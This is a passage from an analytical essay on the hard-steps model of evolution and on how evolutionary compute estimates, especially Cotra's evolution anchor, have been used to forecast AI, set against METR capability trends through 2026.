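We can therefore infer almost nothing from the opening times about how hard each hard lock is, but we can infer something about how many there are. On average, each hard lock takes about as much of the hour as the time left over at the end, so if the person finished with ten minutes to spare, there were probably not a hundred hard locks.

The mathematics is simple. A hard step is so improbable in any short period that, if it happens at all before time runs out, it is about equally likely to have happened at any moment. In a successful history, *n* hard steps therefore behave like *n* points dropped at random along the habitable period and then numbered in order. Each point has probability *f* of landing in the first fraction *f* of the period, so the share of successful planets that finish all *n* steps by then is

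*f*^*n*.

The average gap between steps and the average time remaining after the last step both equal the whole period divided by *n* + 1. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, so *f* = 4.5/5.6, or about 0.80.

| Number of hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth did | Average gap between steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
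| 3 | 52% | 1.4 billion years |
| 7 | 22% | 0.7 billion years |
| 20 | 1% | 0.27 billion years |

Seven hard steps would be unremarkable, twenty would be surprising, and hundreds are practically excluded. Observation selection therefore cannot have hidden a lucky acceleration at every stage of evolution. But the table limits only the number of steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes that a single hard step can have an arbitrarily small probability, which would leave intelligent life extremely rare.

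Estimates of the number of hard steps vary. Carter first proposed one or two, when he expected the Earth to stay habitable for about another five billion years. After climate research cut this to about one billion, Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, preferred five steps, or six if life began on Mars. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) reports a best fit of four and a 95% range from 1 to 16. The estimate also depends on which interval is used. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) uses two: the 1.1 billion habitable years that remain and the roughly 0.4 billion years before life appeared. Each should last about 5.4 billion years divided by one more than the number of steps, so the first implies about four steps and the second about twelve. These estimates are too imprecise to identify which events were hard.

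### Hard steps since the chimpanzee

The model is more informative about the recent past. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last has only just happened. The other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. With three hard steps in total, it is about 0.3%. Two hard steps since the split are therefore very unlikely, but one remains possible, because intelligence should appear soon after the last hard step.

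Even one hard step between crow and human would be something of a coincidence if it could begin only from a brain like a monkey's or a crow's. Such brains became widespread only in about the last 30 million years, and over a billion habitable years remained. If a hard step happened in that time, it would be almost equally likely to happen at any point, so the chance of it happening within the first 30 million years would be only about 3%. This is modest evidence against such a step. The evidence would be weaker if the step could have started from simpler brains, or if the Earth would have become unsuitable for large animals much sooner, which Shulman and Bostrom consider quite conceivable.

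We cannot detect luck from the dates of evolutionary events if it comes either immediately or never. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, that the first design to appear takes over, and that few designs can grow into a human-level brain. Observers would then arise only on planets with a good design, where the timetable would look ordinary. This possibility is one of the hardest to exclude because it is consistent with the evidence from both timing and convergence.

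Catastrophes also make the dates harder to interpret. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo a step. If these disasters harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps tend to cluster near the present, and the growth of complexity over the last 500 million years may include hard steps that earlier writers overlooked. Shulman and Bostrom had considered a similar objection and replied that a longer history also provides more chances to complete the steps, which greatly reduces the effect at plausible rates of catastrophe. The limit on recent hard steps therefore holds best for very short periods, such as the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

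### Does our late arrival mean that intelligence is rare?

Carter drew a bolder conclusion from the same dates. He compared the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence with the lifetime of a star. The two depend on different processes, so he saw no reason to expect them to be similar. If evolution typically needed far less time than the star provides, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically needed far more, intelligence would evolve on very few planets, and on those it would have to appear before time ran out, often near the end. Carter concluded that evolution typically needs far more time than it gets, and that intelligent life is rare.

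*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends Carter's premise that unrelated timescales seldom agree. Of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 38 fall between a tenth of a year and ten years, so a half-life picked at random has about a 1% chance of being within a factor of ten of one year. This supports Carter's argument only if biological and planetary timescales are unrelated. *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (2016) offers another explanation for intelligence arriving late. Planets may differ widely in how long they stay habitable, and if long-lived ones are scarce enough, observers should expect to appear in the second half of their planet's habitable period even without hard steps.

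In the most detailed recent defence of Carter, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues estimated how long four transitions typically take: the origins of life, of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), of sexual reproduction and of human intelligence. For each, they spread their initial credence evenly over orders of magnitude, from the doubling time of fast-growing bacteria to 10^19 years. They then updated on the fossil dates and corrected for observers seeing only successful histories.

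The dates ruled out very fast transitions but could not rule out very slow ones. In the four-transition model, the probability that the transition rates give an Earth-like planet more than a 1% chance of completing the sequence fell from 18% before the update to 0.03% after it.

The estimate of how rare intelligence is depends heavily on the slowest transition rates the model allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the fossils fit a very long expected wait and an absurdly long one equally well, so only the initial assumptions can separate them. They consider tight limits on the waiting time unreasonable because we know so little about these transitions. That is a fair reason to take rarity seriously, but it does not make the model's astronomical odds a measurement.

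They also identify what would change their result. A second independent origin of a transition would rule out extremely long waits for it, whereas finding eukaryotes in 3-billion-year-old rocks would not. Convergent intelligence in crows and octopuses can therefore exclude a hypothesis that no date in our own ancestry could. Adopting SIA, the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers, would also overturn the result.

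Daniel Whitmire challenges the selection effect itself in an argument about the origin of life, summarized in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026). Carter gave the existence of life on Earth a probability of 1 whether life starts easily or not, because we already know it exists. Whitmire replies that old evidence can still test a theory, and that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began. If we do, our existence favours an easy origin. The weakness is that nobody chose the Earth in advance as the planet to check. We ask about it only because life succeeded here. Treating it as a fair test leads to much the same conclusion as SIA without defending SIA's assumption.

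### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question whether the steps were hard at all. They examine five commonly proposed hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for considering it improbable.

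An event can look unique for other reasons. The first lineage to make a breakthrough may crowd out later ones or change the environment so that others can't repeat it. For example, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which life began. Other lineages may also have made the same breakthrough and then died out. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If it had died out in the distant past, we probably wouldn't know it had existed.

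Mills and colleagues explain the long delay before humans by the slow build-up of oxygen. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need almost 90%. The atmosphere reliably reached such levels only about 400 million years ago, so the Earth has been suitable for humans for about 9% of its history. If so, Carter's two timescales are connected, and hard steps are no longer needed to explain our late arrival as a coincidence.

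This is a serious objection to inferring rarity from the dates, but it doesn't show that intelligence is common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version in which land vertebrates and intelligence had to wait for oxygen. Faster rates became more likely, but over 60% of the probability remained on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion. The rise of oxygen may also have been improbable. Carter suggested in 2007 that it was itself a hard step or the result of one. Mills and colleagues accept that, if so, a geological version of the hard-steps model would still hold, and they do not claim to have refuted Carter.

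Their account strengthens the limit on the number of hard steps since animals colonized the land. If the period suitable for humans opened 400 million years ago and will last another 1.1 billion, we arrived 27% of the way through it. By the *f*^*n* formula, only 7% of successful planets would complete two hard steps that early, and 2% would complete three. Dating the start of the period by oxygen also weakens the case for hard steps in the distant past.

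*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that the criticism has reduced the impact of Hanson's model of expanding alien civilizations, which relies on hard steps. Watson still defends the approach in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, but with strict criteria. A candidate hard step must have occurred only once, a criterion that crow-level intelligence fails. Candidates must also be well spaced in time, since a tight cluster is very unlikely to contain more than one hard step.

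Language could be the hard step between crow and human that convergence leaves open. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that two transitions were intrinsically hard: the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they have to develop together. In the game-theoretic models they discuss, this succeeds only under narrow conditions, and small errors or selfish behaviour can make it fail. They present their argument as a conjecture and do not estimate how long either transition would normally take. Even if they are right about language, engineers would not have to repeat that step, because they can give a machine the languages that people already use.

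## How the argument has been used to forecast AI

Engineers trying to repeat evolution could skip some of its work, such as inventing cells. The version of the argument based on evolutionary algorithms depends on how much computation would remain and when computers could do it.

### Replaying a billion years in one

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated the computation needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence, starting from the first nervous systems. They counted neurons because testing candidates usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm, and testing a brain means running it. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals gives 10^25. Humans add little to this figure, since before agriculture there were fewer than ten million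 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

The next input is the computation needed to simulate one neuron, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and models that divide the neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Models that treat groups of neurons as units take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

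| Type of model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for 10^25 neurons at a billion times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | about 10^40 |
| Many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | about 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure is right, but the lower one is a thousand times too small for their inputs. Getting 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with only a thousandth of an operation per second.

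The slip weakens the apparent support for Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest computer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate adds about fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which would almost exactly reach the published low end of 10^31. With the corrected figure, their conclusion is clearly right, since the least demanding replay would take about 120 years of such progress and the most demanding nearly 190.

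Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expected engineers to need far less computation than evolution used, because natural selection does not favor intelligence for its own sake. Much of it acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites. A cleverer brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it, especially where animals die too young to benefit from learning. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck on designs that no small change can improve. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, using gradually harder tests, and change the method when progress stopped.

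Nobody could say how much all this would save, because nobody knew how much of natural selection's work went into intelligence or how many of its dead ends a better search would avoid. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With that much uncertainty, the calculation could not support a date for human-level AI.

### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast dates for transformative AI (TAI), software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI explains that her framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck. She estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and then when better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make the training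 affordable.

Since nobody knew how many operations were needed, Cotra took six estimates from biology and gave each a weight. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. She put the first neurons about 10^16 seconds ago and took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at a time, and she assumed that each performs about 10^4 operations per second, or 10^25 in total. The anchor is therefore

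10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP,

where FLOP, unlike FLOPS, counts operations in total. She gave it a weight of 10%. Scott Alexander's review of the forecast, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts this anchor at 10^45, but the passage from Cotra's report clearly gives 10^41.

Her figure is close to the corrected low end of the 2012 range, since a computer running at 10^34 FLOPS for a year performs about 3 × 10^41 operations. The agreement is partly luck, because the 2012 range extends ten orders of magnitude higher and is based mainly on insects rather than worms.

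Shulman and Bostrom had used their estimate to show that a straightforward replay of evolution was out of reach, whereas Cotra used hers as something like an upper bound on the compute needed for AI. If human-designed algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection, then 10^41 FLOP should be enough. Most of the criticism concerns whether 10^41 FLOP covers what evolution needed, since the bound is only useful if it does.

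### Is one Earth's worth enough?

Sempere objected that neurons need an environment to respond to. A program that learns the board game Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network, and a replay of evolution would similarly have to simulate a world. He did not know how detailed that world would need to be. The video game Minecraft runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might be too much for any existing supercomputer.

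In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation his examples would add. Running one copy of Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and an existing simulation of the atmosphere about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside 10^41. But a single game of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own copy, the total would be about 5 × 10^48 FLOP, because the game takes far more computation than the worm's brain. One blogger estimated that simulating the world atom by atom would take 10^60 FLOP, and even that assumes only one operation per atom per second, which is implausibly few.

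Shulman and Bostrom had anticipated this objection. They thought an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably evolve intelligence more efficiently than a close copy of nature. That seems right, but as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, once engineers choose a smaller world that they think might work, the estimate no longer depends on what evolution needed.

Ege Erdil tried to avoid these choices by starting from energy. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, the Earth's energy could pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then reduced this figure for several reasons:

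- one arithmetic operation probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- real physical systems are 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the minimum;
- most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution;
- the Earth's surface is about a hundred times hotter than 3 kelvin, which makes each erasure a hundred times as expensive.

This left about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the measured efficiency of living things and got much lower totals, 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10^40 using that of the whole body. They call these upper bounds because they assume that most natural processes compute less efficiently than humans do. However, a computer may need far more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses, so neither approach sets an upper bound on the computation needed to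 replay evolution.

A more basic problem is that every estimate so far assumes one Earth's worth of evolution is normally enough to produce intelligence, but Earth may have been lucky. In the median scenario of Robin Hanson's model of expanding civilizations, one such civilization arises per 10^20 planets. Simulating that many Earths at 10^41 FLOP each would take 10^61 FLOP.

Erdil's adjustment is much smaller, at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to 10^47. One long search is far more useful than many short ones. In Hanson's hard-steps model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available. To improve the odds by a factor of 10^20, one simulated planet must run about 2,000 times longer if there are six steps, about 5 million times longer if there are three, and 10^20 times longer if there is only one. Six orders of magnitude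 is therefore a reasonable allowance within Hanson's model, but not a general limit. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, where only one planet in 10^1000 succeeds, no computer could run enough simulations to make up the difference.

Erdil also gives a reason for making no adjustment. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, and hard steps are typically about 300 million years apart, the last hard step probably came before them. The evidence on timing since the human and chimpanzee lines separated is consistent with this. But the evolution anchor covers the whole period since the first neurons, which is long enough for two or three hard steps at that spacing. An engineer starting from simple nervous systems would have to repeat any of those steps that involved the design of brains.

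### How the forecast fared

Cotra's report gave a median date of around 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. Alexander's review, using later data from Epoch AI, finds that the main error was underestimating the rate of progress. Cotra's figures implied that effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

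Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, somewhat faster than Cotra had assumed. Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency grew about threefold a year when she had expected about 1.3-fold. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She relied chiefly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimize for it directly. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like matching the 2012 system. When another analyst put the newer growth rates into a successor to her model, the predicted date moved to about 2030.

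Alexander considers this a partial success, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced a good forecast. He also defends the strange collection of anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel and that using only the most plausible one, based on the human brain, barely changes the result.

Critics can reply that averaging helps only if the method for choosing the estimates is sound, and that an evolution anchor consisting mostly of computation by worms suggests it was not. This reply seems correct. Critics can also point to models that spend more computation on reasoning before they answer, which sped up progress from about 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of Cotra's report, had warned that a new approach could overtake her extrapolations, and this arguably was one. Alexander thinks it was too small to count, so the dispute is partly about what qualifies as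 a new approach. The forecast's record tells us little about evolution, because the evolution anchor contributed so little to the result.

More recent forecasters rely less on biology. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and people directed and checked it. The review discusses Shulman and Bostrom in a section headed "Observation Selection Effects and Evolutionary Arguments", but its chapter on forecasting methods covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models of computing power and measured trends. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a robust signal and predictions of particular years as a weak one. They say that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's model or its successor, and that the link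 from brain-sized computation to general intelligence is assumed rather than shown.

### What engineers have achieved by December 2026

According to Sarma and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. At that growth rate, the largest training runs of 2026 would use between about 4 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP, at least thirteen orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor of 10^41. They would reach the anchor in roughly 17 to 24 more years, far sooner than Shulman and Bostrom's century or more. But much of the growth comes from companies spending more money, and their spending cannot keep multiplying at this pace for decades.

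Models have become very capable with this comparatively small amount of computation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that the length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mainly software.

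The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another.

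Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that required judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models match or beat skilled people at much of the coding they are tested on, but human-level AI would also have to manage work that requires judgment.

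AI is now helping to develop its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labour must speed up to double the overall rate of AI progress. Progress comes from companies using more computation as well as from better algorithms, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. In a simple model that gives these two inputs equal importance, labour must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four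 to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the present speedup in labour is about tenfold. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That is much earlier than 2050, but the calculation depends on a simple model, and the extrapolation depends on the feedback continuing.

Engineers have now built systems that do long and difficult intellectual work, which is much better evidence about what engineers can do than anything in the history of life. In 2012, the step from evolution having produced intelligence to engineers being able to produce it needed support from outside biology, and these systems supply much of that support. Someone who now doubts that human-level AI is feasible has to explain why progress would stop short of the remaining abilities, and the difficulty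 of evolving a brain does not explain that.

### The head start from human writing

Language models start by learning from an enormous quantity of human writing, which preserves thousands of years of accumulated culture. A model that learns to write a proof from examples has not had to discover language or the idea of proof. The FLOP in its training run leave out the computation, by human brains and by evolution, that made those examples possible. So although the training run uses at least thirteen orders of magnitude less computation than evolution did, this does not show that engineers have repeated evolution's work with that much less.

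For the same reason, the success of language models is poor evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve. Even if the Hard Intelligence scenario is true and humans exist because of an extraordinary fluke, our libraries would contain the same books, and engineers could train the same models on them. Any civilization able to build computers will probably have plenty of its own writing to train on, however unlikely it was to arise. The success of language models can therefore support the evolutionary argument's conclusion without supporting its premise that human intelligence was not hard to evolve.

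Models learn by trial and error as well as by imitation. Much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. This resembles the directed selection that Shulman and Bostrom thought would save engineers much effort, and it can produce methods that no person wrote down. But the process usually begins with a model that has already learned from human text, and it works best where a computer can check the answers.

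How much this dependence matters may soon become clear, because language models could run out of new human text to train on. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will have used all the available high-quality public human writing between 2026 and 2032. If progress continues mainly through reinforcement learning and machine-generated data, that will show that models can go well beyond the human text they started from, although they will still have started from it. A direct test of how hard intelligence is to evolve would have to start with simple networks, without human examples, and improve them only through selection. If such a test needed close to 10^41 FLOP, it would be far beyond any existing computer.
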